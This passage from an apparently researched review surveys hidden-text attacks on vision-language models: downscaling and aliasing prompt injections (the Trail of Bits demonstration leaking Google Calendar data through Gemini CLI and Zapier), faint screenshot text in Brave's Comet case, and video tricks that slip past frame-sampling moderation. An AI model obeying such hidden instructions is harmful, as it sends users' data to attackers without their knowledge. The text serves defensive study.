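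The last row comes from a separate pair of runs, in which the matching copy scored 84.6. Peng and colleagues take the six-point difference as evidence that the copy supplies visual information about the particular image. That is reasonable, but the wrong copy still scored 37 points higher than no copy, so most of the benefit in that comparison can't have come from the contents of the matching picture. The presence of a second image may change how the teacher responds, perhaps by making it treat the task as reading something obscure. Similarly, a wrong answer worked better than none. The method clearly works on this model, but only part of the result can be explained by the teacher passing on what it sees in the reduced copy.

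When the student learned only the teacher's top choice at each point, it scored 68.3, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Combining teachers that used three different sizes of copy also worked less well than using a single teacher with the one-eighth copy.

In another experiment, training only the student's language part raised its score to just 29.3, while training only its image encoder raised it to 71.1. After the full training, the AUC for identifying characters rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Chinese and from 0.61 to 0.78 for Latin letters. Qu and colleagues had also needed to change the encoder to get good results from their classifier for hateful illusions. Together these results suggest that the main obstacle was how weakly the encoder represented each character, and that training the language part to make better use of the existing representation would achieve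 little.

To check that the student was using the right parts of the picture, the researchers replaced the tokens for the hidden characters, plus a margin around them, with an average of the background. Accuracy on a set of generated pictures fell from 90.5% to 71.5%. Replacing the same number of background tokens had no effect. The student still read most of the words without the tokens that covered them, probably because the encoder's self-attention had already spread information about the characters to neighbouring patches.

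For the Chinese character meaning "search", the untrained model's likely alternatives included characters that sound similar, which suggests that it was relying partly on its knowledge of language. With a reduced copy, its guesses shifted towards characters that look similar. Training had a similar effect on the student. The correlation between a candidate's probability and its visual resemblance to the right character rose from 0.13 to 0.29, though this covers only 120 characters and only the model's most likely alternatives.

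The method doesn't transfer to every model. InternVL3.5-8B improved from 12.1 to 73.4, compared with 60.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, but Ministral 3-3B reached only 12.5, compared with 48.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ministral's teacher often failed to reproduce the text even when it had the answer. For example, when given an author's name as the correct transcription, it wrote a description of a book. Training also didn't help the student read the faintest patterns, which had lost most of the letters' strokes.

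### A second view at review time

A platform that rents a commercial model can't retrain it, but it can add a reduced copy of the image. Doing so raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 26.5 to 59.0, and a copy takes up only about 64 tokens. However, accuracy on questions about diagrams fell from 86.7% to 52.4%. Peng and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it may well come from giving the model a second, tiny diagram with illegible labels where it would normally get only one.

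A platform could probably avoid this by submitting the copy in a separate request that asks only about hidden text. The 40-pixel copies scored 68.6 on their own, better than the original and the one-eighth copy submitted together. But the original would still need a separate review, since the copy loses small print. For Claude and GPT-6 Astra, replacing the original with a smaller copy brought no improvement.

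It is also unclear which copy to use. Chen and Soydaner argue that the most revealing view varies by image, and the results for Qwen3.5-9B support this. The 40-pixel size worked much better on SquintBench, but the one-eighth size worked better on HC-Bench.

Xu and colleagues trained a small model, VACoT-3B, to decide when to request a crop, a different size, a rotation or noise removal. It answered 55% of the AdvOCR questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 22% without these tools. It requested no extra view for two-thirds of ordinary text-reading questions but usually requested one for AdvOCR, so the extra processing is mostly limited to suspicious images. GPT-5 scored 17%, but the comparison favors VACoT-3B because its training included similar adversarial pictures and the test's designers chose questions that GPT-5 had answered incorrectly.

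*Seeing beyond the pixels*, a research page from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, goes further and argues that fine-tuning can't replace changing how the image is viewed. Thoughtworks fine-tuned four models on more than 9,000 images with six kinds of hidden text. On text in the coarse structure, the models reached between 38% and 58% accuracy. A system that first identified the type of illusion, then shrank and blurred these images and increased their contrast, reached 92%. On text broken up by stripes, that system reached 90%, while all four fine-tuned models reached at least 95%.

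The SquintBench results contradict the general claim, since training alone raised one model's score from 26.5 to 88.6. The studies may disagree because Thoughtworks counts correct decisions about safe and unsafe images, while SquintBench scores transcriptions. The encoder may also matter. When Peng and colleagues froze it, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 27.3 on SquintBench, compared with 72.5 when they trained it too. The Thoughtworks page doesn't specify which parts of the models its researchers trained.

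### Text that isn't there

A model that has learned to look for faint writing may start to find it in clouds and foliage. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026), a study of historical documents, distinguishes this kind of hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible word with no visual evidence for it, from a recognition error such as mistaking an "e" for a "c" in a damaged scan.

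SquintBench can't measure hallucination on clean images, because every image in it contains text. The commercial models' failures hint at the risk. When Claude received the 40-pixel copies instead of the originals, its empty answers fell from 437 to 162, but its transcriptions that scored zero rose from 307 to 607. Some of these may be poor attempts at the real characters, and others may be invented text. Gemini's empty answers fell from 445 to 21 without such a rise, so shrinking doesn't always have this effect.

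Peng and colleagues included 1,267 text-free images in the training, with an empty list as the correct answer, which should discourage false readings. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often the trained student reads text in images that have none. The 500 text-free images in SquintCtrl could provide a first figure, but the researchers used them only to test the encoder.

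## SpookyBench: text that exists only in motion

The hidden text in SquintBench appears when a reviewer shrinks the image. A video can instead hide text in motion, as Ghost Font does, so that the text vanishes when the viewer pauses. A reviewer who checks only single frames will miss it, just as someone who sees a hybrid image from only one distance misses the second picture, but shrinking or blurring a frame doesn't reveal the text. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) presents SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 such videos. Six people identified the content of 98% of the videos. None of the 29 models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the content of any.

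### How moving dots spell a word

Most of the videos hide a word or the outline of an object, and software builds them in four steps:

1. It draws the word as a black-and-white template, which marks the pixels that belong to the letters.
2. It fills two sheets with random black and white dots, one for the letters and one for the background.
3. In every frame, it shows the first sheet inside the letters and the second sheet everywhere else.
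4. Between frames, it slides the first sheet up and the second one down. The letters stay where they are, like windows with a moving pattern behind them.

If A is the sheet for the letters, B is the sheet for the background and v is the number of rows that each sheet moves per frame, the pixel in column x and row y of frame t is:

F_t(x, y) = A(x, y + vt) inside the letters

F_t(x, y) = B(x, y − vt) outside them

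A single frame therefore shows only random dots, both inside and outside the letters. A pixel is equally likely to be white in either area, so the same frame could just as easily have come from a video of a different word, or of no word. (Some videos use dots up to three pixels wide, and a letter's edge could cut through these and leave a faint trace.) Averaging many frames doesn't reveal the word either, because the letters and the background blend into the same grey.

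In principle, software can recover the template from two neighbouring frames. The second frame matches the first shifted up by v rows inside a letter and down outside it, so the software can test which shift fits each small area.

People do something similar without effort. Things that move together look like one object, a principle that Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group what they see, called common fate. Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2019), in *Seeing Things in Random-Dot Videos*, studied a related effect, in which each frame has new dots, with slightly more of them along an outline. People couldn't see the outline in a single frame but saw it easily in the video. An algorithm that combined frames over a short period and then searched for improbable lines performed much like people did. SpookyBench requires more than adding up frames, because only the direction of movement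 distinguishes the letters from the background.

Many computer vision systems also lack this ability. In *GenMatter* (2026), 150 people judged which moving dots belonged to the same object. FlowSAM, a system that uses motion to divide a video into objects, gave answers that barely correlated with theirs (r² = 0.04).

### Frame rate and training

Upadhyay and colleagues also showed 120 of the videos to three people and four models at different frame rates.

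| Frames per second | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% |

At one frame per second, people do as badly as the models, presumably because the dots jump too far for the eye to connect one position with the next. People need a higher frame rate to recognise words than objects. At 10 frames per second, they recognised 80% of the objects but only 36% of the words.

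The models' wrong answers had nothing to do with the videos. The Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup", and one model repeated part of the question. The researchers fine-tuned two models on as many as 1,100 of these videos, but both still scored 0% on new ones. They also trained two vision systems, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, on the simpler question of whether a video hid anything, and neither did much better than guessing.

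Upadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that the models' architecture can't extract this kind of information may be too strong. V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 received clips of 256 by 256 pixels, while the originals were 960 by 540, with dots one to three pixels wide. If the software shrank the frames instead of cropping them, it blended many of the dots into grey before training began.

The models can read the words once other software has found the motion. The researchers used a standard optical flow method, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, and drew the boundaries between differently moving areas onto the noise. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose to 52%. Both models still failed on almost all 57 videos made from real footage of moving objects, where optical flow produced only broken outlines.

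### Newer models

The 2026 project page for *Time Blindness* still lists 0% for every model. In *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 600 puzzles designed as CAPTCHAs. Each puzzle hides a four-character string, a rotating object or a human action in moving dots and offers six possible answers, so random guessing would score about 16.7%. People got 99.6% right. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 14% and 17% when they used a web browser and saw only screenshots. Given 10 frames per second of video, they scored 19% to 20%.

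When the researchers removed the background dots, all three models read every string, so they could recognise the characters. But the test doesn't fully establish whether they failed with the dots present because they can't perceive motion or because they saw too few frames. People also missed most of the words in SpookyBench at 10 frames per second, and nobody tested people at that rate on these puzzles.

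No model in either benchmark succeeded by reading the frames directly. The closest result is a report that chatbots could read Ghost Font with the right prompting. A model that can run its own code could compute the optical flow, but neither benchmark allowed for this.

### Motion in ordinary videos

Few uploads consist of random dots, so it matters more in practice whether models also miss motion in ordinary scenes. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they often do. In one of its REVEAL tests, the scene stays still while the view pans left or right, tilts up or down, or zooms in or out. People named the movement correctly 98% of the time, while the eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Random guessing would score 16.7%.

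Another test cut a picture into quarters and showed the models either one quarter per frame or all four in one frame. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40% of the questions correctly when the quarters were in separate frames and 76% when they were together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4% to 48%, and people went from 84% to 96%. The pixels were the same in both cases, so much of the models' difficulty came from having to combine them over time.

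Sethuraman and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using simple classifiers like those in the SquintBench study. From the encoder's output, a classifier could tell which of four camera movements a video contained only 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and classifiers at later stages did no better. The encoder combines neighbouring frames by something close to averaging, which discards most of the difference between them. But a classifier could tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards 73% of the time from the encoder's output and only 53% late in the language part, where guessing gives 50%. So the encoder fails to capture some kinds of motion, and later stages lose others. The researchers could not examine the commercial models this way.

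The weakness therefore extends beyond noise, but it isn't permanent. A model trained on camera motion in *When Left Is Right?* (2026) scored 88% on a different test, CameraBench. Newer general models perform unevenly. *Lost in Motion* (2026) showed four of them videos of moving gauges at five frames per second. In one example, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both read the needle's starting position correctly, but GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the needle while Gemini 3 Pro didn't detect that it had moved. In another example, all four models failed.

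### What a reviewer never receives

Automated reviewers rarely process every frame, because each one takes computing time. Suppose a one-minute clip runs at 30 frames per second and the software sends the reviewer one frame per second. The reviewer receives 60 of the clip's 1,800 frames but none of the 1,799 changes from one frame to the next, because no two of the frames it receives are consecutive.

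If one frame per second is sampled from a video that runs at 30 frames per second, an offensive picture that appears for a fifth of a second at a random moment has a 20% chance of being included, because it fills six frames and the sample takes one in 30. A word made of moving dots can stay on screen for the whole minute and still be missed, because each of the 60 sampled frames looks like noise.

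Many video models take a fixed number of frames, often 8, 16 or 32, however long the video is. For a two-minute video, 16 frames means about one every eight seconds. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Song and colleagues tested five open models that work from small samples of frames. They added violent, criminal or pornographic footage that people could see clearly to ordinary videos, and checked whether the models' descriptions mentioned it. In most cases, the models left it out more than 90% of the time. Sparse sampling explains only part of this, because even when the footage was in every frame, each model omitted it at least 71% of the time on average.

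A later study with the same first author distinguishes harm that a video safety check misses because it skips frames from harm that no single frame shows. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, reconstructed a typical safety check for AI-generated video, which scores 8 of a clip's 97 frames and blocks the clip if any score is too high. They then rescored all 97 frames of the harmful clips that had passed. About a third contained an unsafe frame that the check had not sampled. The rest passed on every frame, because the harm lay in an action that unfolded over the clip.

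Scoring more frames can't solve the second problem. If s(f) is the score for frame f, the score for the whole clip is:

b = max( s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f₉₇) )

Shuffling the frames doesn't change the largest score, so a check based on that score must pass the frames in their harmful order if it passes them in a harmless one. People do notice the order: the 110 participants in a user study would have blocked 71% of the clips that passed the check, but only 16% of the shuffled versions and 5% of harmless clips.

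The one-third figure depends on the checker, though, which was Q16. That classifier flagged less than a quarter of the hateful illusions, so a person might have objected to some of the frames it passed. A leading VLM used in its place still missed most of these clips.

### Defences

Sampling more frames, or choosing them better, helps a reviewer catch images it would otherwise skip. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2026) describes a method from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It divides a video into shots by comparing the content of its frames, then picks a typical frame from each shot and the one that differs most from its surroundings. The researchers developed a test with pictures that appear for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, based on patterns they had seen on TikTok. A reviewer that takes one frame every two seconds would catch such a picture only 5% to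 10% of the time. The new method caught more of them than sampling at fixed intervals did, and the researchers report "substantially higher recall" in TikTok's own moderation, without giving a figure.

A simpler option is to review the same video several times at different sampling rates. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of harmful videos featuring teenagers, used four rates between 0.3 and 1 frame per second. When a flag from any one of the four reviews was enough, the method detected up to 97% of the harmful videos.

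Neither approach would reveal a SpookyBench word, since every frame is noise and none stands out. The model needs the motion in visible form, such as the boundaries that raised GPT-4o's score to 59%. Software has to calculate these from neighbouring frames, so it needs the full video even if the model then receives only one annotated frame per second. Upadhyay and colleagues tried this only on videos with hidden content, so their results don't show how often a model would mistakenly find words in the motion of leaves or traffic. Gains on ordinary footage have been small so far. *Motion-as-Prompt* (2026), which draws the paths of moving objects onto selected frames, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on real-world videos from 51.8% to 53.2%, while another method reached 57.2%.

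Cao, Guo and colleagues instead tested a detector that uses the order of the frames. It distinguished the harmful clips from their shuffled versions with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.5 for checking frames one by one. This shows that the order carries a usable signal, but the AUC is too low for automatic removal.

A person watching a video at normal speed can catch both text that exists only in motion and pictures that appear very briefly. Moderation tools that show a row of stills would hide the text by removing the motion, and people can't read anything in SpookyBench at one frame per second. Pausing for a closer look also makes the word disappear. Playback is less reliable for the brief pictures, because a person can easily miss something that lasts a tenth of a second. A sampler that looks for the odd frame out may do better.

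## Image scaling: instructions that appear when a system shrinks a picture

In the cases so far, people could usually read something that a model missed. Shrinking an image can do the reverse. The picture looks normal to a person at full size, but when software shrinks it for the model, the smaller copy contains a written instruction. If the model obeys it, the prompt injection has worked without the user having any chance to notice it.

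Hiding instructions this way is easy with some shrinking methods and very hard with others, depending on how many pixels of the original the software uses to calculate each pixel of the small copy.

### One pixel in 64

Suppose software reduces an image from 4,096 pixels per side to 512. Each pixel in the small copy represents a block of 8 by 8, or 64 pixels, in the original. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. The original has about 16.8 million pixels, but only 262,144 of them affect the result, so an attacker who sets those pixels can determine the whole small image. They are scattered thinly across the original, so a person viewing it at full size may not notice the changes.

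Image-scaling attacks exploit aliasing, in which sampling a pattern too sparsely turns it into a different pattern. A row of 512 pixels can hold at most 256 cycles. If the original has fine stripes with 500 cycles across its width, shrinking it to 512 pixels by nearest-neighbour sampling doesn't remove them. Each sample falls slightly earlier in the cycle than the one before, so the small copy shows 12 broad cycles that were not in the original. Aliasing in time makes car wheels seem to turn backwards on film.

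Area scaling avoids most of this by averaging all 64 pixels in each block. Changing one pixel from black to white then raises the block's brightness by only about 4 out of 255, whereas changing the sampled pixel in nearest-neighbour scaling would raise it by the full 255. The 12 false stripes would keep only about 2% of their contrast. An attacker has to change a large share of a dark block's pixels to make it light, and people can see that at full size.

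Other common methods fall in between. Bilinear and bicubic scaling combine several pixels around each sampling point and give the nearest ones the most weight. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out a limit on the share of pixels that any such method uses. For a square image it is:

r ≤ (σ ÷ β)²

Here r is the share of the original's pixels that count, β is the number of times smaller each side becomes, and σ is the width in pixels of the window that the method combines. Quiring and colleagues also read the source code of three widely used image libraries to find σ for each method. With β at 8, as in the example, the results are:

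| Method | Window width | Share of original pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 in 64 |
| Bilinear, in OpenCV or TensorFlow | 2 | At most 1 in 16 |
| Bicubic, in OpenCV or TensorFlow | 4 | At most 1 in 4 |
| Area | 8 | All |
| Bilinear, in Pillow | 16 | All, with overlapping windows |

As the last row shows, Pillow widens its window as the reduction gets larger, while the other two libraries (in the 2020 versions) did not. Two programs that both offer "bilinear" scaling could therefore differ completely in how exposed they were to the attack.

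### The first attacks and defences

The first attacks hid whole pictures instead of text. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) automatically generated "camouflage images", whose content changes dramatically after scaling. The images fooled several image classifiers, and the researchers also tested mainstream web browsers. An attacker normally has to know the scaling method and the final size, but the images also caused obvious errors in cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, which kept those details hidden.

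Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a planted picture doesn't exploit a weakness in the model. A classifier that receives a clean picture of a dog and labels it "dog" is working correctly, even if the uploaded image showed a cat at full size. Making the classifier more accurate or robust would not help.

Quiring and colleagues tested how well such images deceive a classifier and people. They altered 600 photographs so that each became a different photograph when shrunk to the 224 by 224 pixels their classifier needed. The classifier's output matched the planted picture almost every time, and in 87% of cases even with the most resistant combination of library and method tested. People were harder to fool. Thirty-six participants looked at a sample of the altered photographs and were asked which of three subjects they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the planted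 subject once the original was more than five times the width and height of the copy. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they always spotted it.

Area scaling resisted even attacks that the researchers designed specifically for it. They could still control how the small copy looked, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the planted picture was visible there in every case. One of these attacks typically changed around half of the pixels.

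They also proposed a selective median filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaling method. It finds the pixels the method will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours the method will also use. The median is the middle value, so a few extreme pixels barely affect it. The filter stopped every attack, restored the original classification of at least 99.6% of the altered images, and left the classification of about 99% of ordinary images unchanged. Attackers who knew about the filter began to succeed only when they changed roughly 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left obvious marks.

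These defences add some processing time, since reading every pixel is slower than skipping some. But both area scaling and the median filter took far less time than running the classifier, which was much smaller than today's VLMs.

A system can also look for signs of tampering and reject the file. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reported reliable detection of attacks that replace the whole scaled-down image, even when the attacker knew about the detector. It also reported strong detection when only a minor part of the image had changed. The second result is probably more relevant here, because a hidden instruction may need only a small area.

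### Trail of Bits and the stolen calendar

The early attacks relied on classifiers that forced every image to one small size. Many newer models accept a range of sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, used this step to plant text instead of photographs. In the published example, the text emerges from dark areas of the picture, where changes in brightness are hard to notice.

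The attack worked on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. It also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google's Vertex AI platform, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits believes many other products are vulnerable.

In the most serious demonstration, the researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets software carry out actions in other apps. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user never saw the shrunken copy or the instructions in it. The model followed the instructions, and Zapier emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker without asking for confirmation.

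To leak data, this attack relied on automatic approval as well as the instruction hidden in the picture. Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI turned on a setting called "trust", which approved every action in advance. Without it, the user would have seen a request to email calendar data immediately after uploading a picture, which ought to look suspicious.

Vertex AI Studio, the part of the platform where people try out models, displayed the full-size image instead of the shrunken one the model received. This was arguably worse than having no preview, because a careful user who checked the image would have checked the wrong one.

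Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products but not how often it would work. Its researchers also first had to work out which scaling method each product used. The firm released Anamorpher, an open-source tool for creating and examining such images, which makes testing easier for both defenders and attackers. A follow-up talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other automatic conversions, including changes to audio.

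### What the companies have changed

The disclosure doesn't mention a reply or a fix from Google, Zapier or Genspark. In August 2026 the manual for Gemini CLI still listed the "trust" setting, which skips all confirmations for a connected server, but it was off by default. Zapier's instructions from July 2026 had users run a command and then log in, and their summary didn't mention switching the setting on. By August the equivalent Zapier page covered Antigravity, another Google coding tool, instead. The exact route to the calendar has probably closed, but this conclusion is based on the manuals rather than a retest. The manuals also don't show whether the products still shrink images in the same way.

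Google did fix two other flaws in Gemini CLI that involved misplaced trust but not images. The security firm Tracebit found that the tool could run a malicious command without showing it to the user. According to SC Media, Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June 2025 and Google fixed it on 25 July. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* says the new version displays the commands it is trying to run and requires approval for suspicious ones. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a fix for the second flaw, which had let the tool, when run automatically, load settings from any folder it was working in without anyone's approval.

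Google responded to the Tracebit report by saying that the tool's security depends on sandboxing, which restricts what a program can do on the user's computer. Tracebit pointed out that the sandbox was off by default. Even if it had been on, it might not have protected the calendar data, which left through an online service that the user had deliberately connected.

Google Cloud acknowledges the wider problem in its guidance on MCP, warning that coding agents generally run with all of their user's privileges and can mistake data for instructions.

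### How small the copy has to be

Trail of Bits showed what can happen to one user. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often hidden instructions become readable and found much tighter limits.

One study used ControlNet to generate textured scenes with short instructions hidden in the pattern of light and dark. The 300 test images combined 30 instructions with 10 kinds of scene. Four commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, described each image at 512 by 512 pixels and again at a smaller size. Another model compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. An attack counted as a success only if the model missed the instruction at full size and reported it in the smaller copy.

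| Size of the small copy | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels, all four models scored between 54% and 63%. The original QR Code Monster averaged 41%. A general image generator without a template scored 13%, which suggests that a plain text request is a poor way to hide words.

The decline at larger sizes follows partly from the definition. A 336-pixel copy differs little from the 512-pixel original, so a model that misses the text in one will usually miss it in the other. The decline still matters in practice because few systems shrink a picture to 64 pixels before a VLM processes it, and even the older LLaVA-1.5 works at 336. Zhao and colleagues describe the 64-pixel setting as a stress test, not a claim about how deployed models work.

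Moderation is a likely exception. The 40-pixel copies that helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Qwen models read hidden advertisements are well within the range where these attacks succeed. A platform that adds a tiny copy to catch hidden slurs could also expose its reviewer to hidden instructions. A reviewer that can only label images can't access anyone's calendar, but an instruction might still cause it to approve the picture.

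The study also leaves open what people would see. It defines success as a model not reporting the text at full size, and explicitly does not claim that the text is invisible to humans. Since the instructions are in the coarse structure, as in other pictures made this way, some viewers could probably read them by squinting or stepping back. In the 2020 study, by contrast, volunteers looked directly for planted photographs.

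These size limits also don't apply to the kind of image that Trail of Bits used. An aliasing attack depends on how many times smaller the picture becomes, so the reduced copy can still be fairly large. Shrinking a picture from 4,096 pixels wide to 512 gives an attacker a better chance than shrinking one from 512 to 336. If an attacker needed the fivefold reduction at which most of Quiring's participants stopped noticing, a service that keeps 2,576 pixels on the long side would be vulnerable only to images with almost 13,000 pixels or more on that side. This is a rough guide at best, because a few words in a dark corner may be easier to hide than an entire photograph.

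Success rates also depend on how much the attacker can learn from the target. *Chameleon* (2025) reports an 84.5% success rate across a range of scaling factors for a method that repeatedly adjusts an image based on the model's replies. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, fixed their test images before testing them on any of the four models.

### Reading an instruction and acting on it

A model that reads a hidden instruction may still ignore it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues placed the images on a web page next to ordinary buttons and ten simulated attacker controls. They then gave two agents, one running on Gemini 3 Flash and the other on GPT-4o, a task to complete on the page.

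| | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, new images | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the hidden instruction | 37.3% | 67.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Took an action the attacker wanted | 2.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 3.7% |

The agents acted on the text in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% at baseline. Over 300 trials, Gemini acted on it 12 times, compared with 7 at baseline, and GPT-4o 11 times, compared with 5, so chance could explain much of the difference. The agents sometimes reported hidden text in the baseline images, so those images evidently contained it too, and the 2% is not the rate for harmless pictures.

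The reading figures are also higher than an attacker could expect, because the task told the agents to identify the hidden text. An agent booking a flight or filling in a form would not be told to look for it. The pictures appeared on the page at full size, and Gemini 3 Flash reported 68% of the instructions. At the same size, it had missed at least 54% when asked only to describe the images and any text in them.

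A 4% rate would still be a problem for an attack that is so easy to repeat. The harm also depends on what the agent can do, not only on how often it follows hidden instructions, so the agents' resistance to the attack in this test shouldn't reassure someone like the Gemini CLI user, whose software had permission to send email without asking.

### Why ordinary filters failed

Zhao and colleagues then tried five ordinary ways of cleaning up an image before it reaches the model, including area scaling, a median filter and a blur. They tested these defences on a different set of 100 images and a different target model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and between 67% and 69% of the time with each of the five defences.

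This result differs from those of 2020, when area scaling and a median filter worked well, because the two studies used different kinds of image. An aliasing attack depends on scattered pixels, which averaging dilutes and a median filter discards. The newer images contain instructions in their coarse structure, which blurring and averaging both preserve. Blurring helped GPT-4o find hidden hate for the same reason. Switching to area scaling therefore protects a developer well against aliasing attacks but hardly at all against the newer images.

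### ScaleGuard

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, checks whether an image shows different text at different sizes. It makes nine reduced copies of each image, using three sizes and three scaling methods, and has a model read the text in these copies and in the 512-pixel view. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text absent from the full-size view appears consistently in the reduced copies.

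The researchers set ScaleGuard's thresholds on one group of images and tested it on others. Among 70 attack images, the number of successful attacks fell from 43 (61.4%) to 17 (24.3%). They then simulated an attacker who had access to the detector and retrained the image generator on examples that had slipped past it. On 40 new images, ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It caught a smaller share of these images, 27.5% compared with 40%, but remained useful. The researchers simulated only one round of retraining, and a persistent attacker could continue.

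ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless images in the two tests. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be a lot for a busy service. The harmless images were also matched to the attack images. The study doesn't cover other images that ordinary users might upload, such as a shop sign or a poster whose lettering becomes clearer when small.

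The results depended heavily on how strictly the researchers counted success. With a judge that required an exact match, undefended attacks had a much lower success rate of 15.7%, which ScaleGuard still reduced to 5.7%.

ScaleGuard also needs ten views of every image, and the paper doesn't report how long that takes. A service could reduce the computation by using a small model for the check, or by running it only when an agent has access to something sensitive. ScaleGuard hasn't been tested on aliasing attacks. If an image is built for one scaling method and size, its hidden instructions might not appear in copies made with others, so the nine copies would need to include the one that the real system makes.

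### Leaving images alone, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends not shrinking images at all and limiting the size of uploads instead, so that there is no small copy in which new text could appear. The GPT-6 models that Vohra and Xu tested already work roughly this way. Trail of Bits advises against just searching for the safest scaling method, because other methods may be open to attack too. Leaving images at full size takes more computing per image, and users with big photographs have to crop or shrink them first. If they shrink them with a vulnerable program, new text may appear in the copy on their own computer, but they can at least look at that copy before uploading it.

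If a system must shrink images, Trail of Bits recommends that it show the user a preview of what the model sees, even in command-line tools. This works for text hidden either by aliasing or in the coarse structure, provided the preview is the actual file the model receives, because a second copy made by different software might not contain the text. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that command-line users in particular often can't see the rescaled image before the model processes it.

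A preview also helps only if somebody looks at it. A person who uploads one picture to a chatbot might look, but an agent that browses the web may process hundreds of pictures while its user is doing something else. Even a user who checks the preview will miss text that is too faint for people to see at any size.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions can stop an attack even when nobody has noticed the hidden text. Trail of Bits considers this kind of safeguard the strongest defence because it also limits the damage from instructions in emails, web pages and documents. In the calendar demonstration, asking the user before sending the data would have given them a chance to stop it.

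The drawback is that people find the questions annoying. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the tool asks for approval every time an agent writes to a log, which makes unattended work impossible. The complaint is reasonable, since writing to a log is harmless. But someone tired of these requests may turn them off for everything, or click "Accept" without reading.

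Asking for approval only when an action could do real harm should reduce that temptation. For example, the system could read a calendar automatically but need approval to email its contents to a new address. Users can also withhold a capability altogether. Gemini CLI lets them list which of a server's tools the model may use, so someone who only wants help with scheduling could leave out the email tool.

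The confirmation request also has to describe the action accurately. In the flaw Tracebit found, the screen showed only part of the command that the computer ran, so a user could approve something that looked harmless and get something else. A confirmation box can mislead a person much as a full-size picture does when its small copy shows something different.

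## Comet screenshots: text too faint for people that an assistant reads

Scaling attacks work only when software shrinks the picture, but an attacker can also write instructions in text too faint for people to notice. On 21 October 2025 the browser company Brave described such an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that can open pages and click on things using the user's logins.

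Users can also take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in a picture as faint light blue text on yellow. In their demonstration, the page showed a yellow wall with shuttered windows, and the user asked who the author was. The assistant followed the hidden instructions to look up the user's email address and send it to another website.

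Brave thinks text-recognition software extracted the words and Comet then gave them to its language model along with the user's question, without separating the two. Comet's code isn't public, so Brave couldn't confirm the first step. Brave also gave no success rate. It competes with Perplexity and was building a similar assistant, but Perplexity doesn't seem to have disputed the demonstration.

### Perplexity's response

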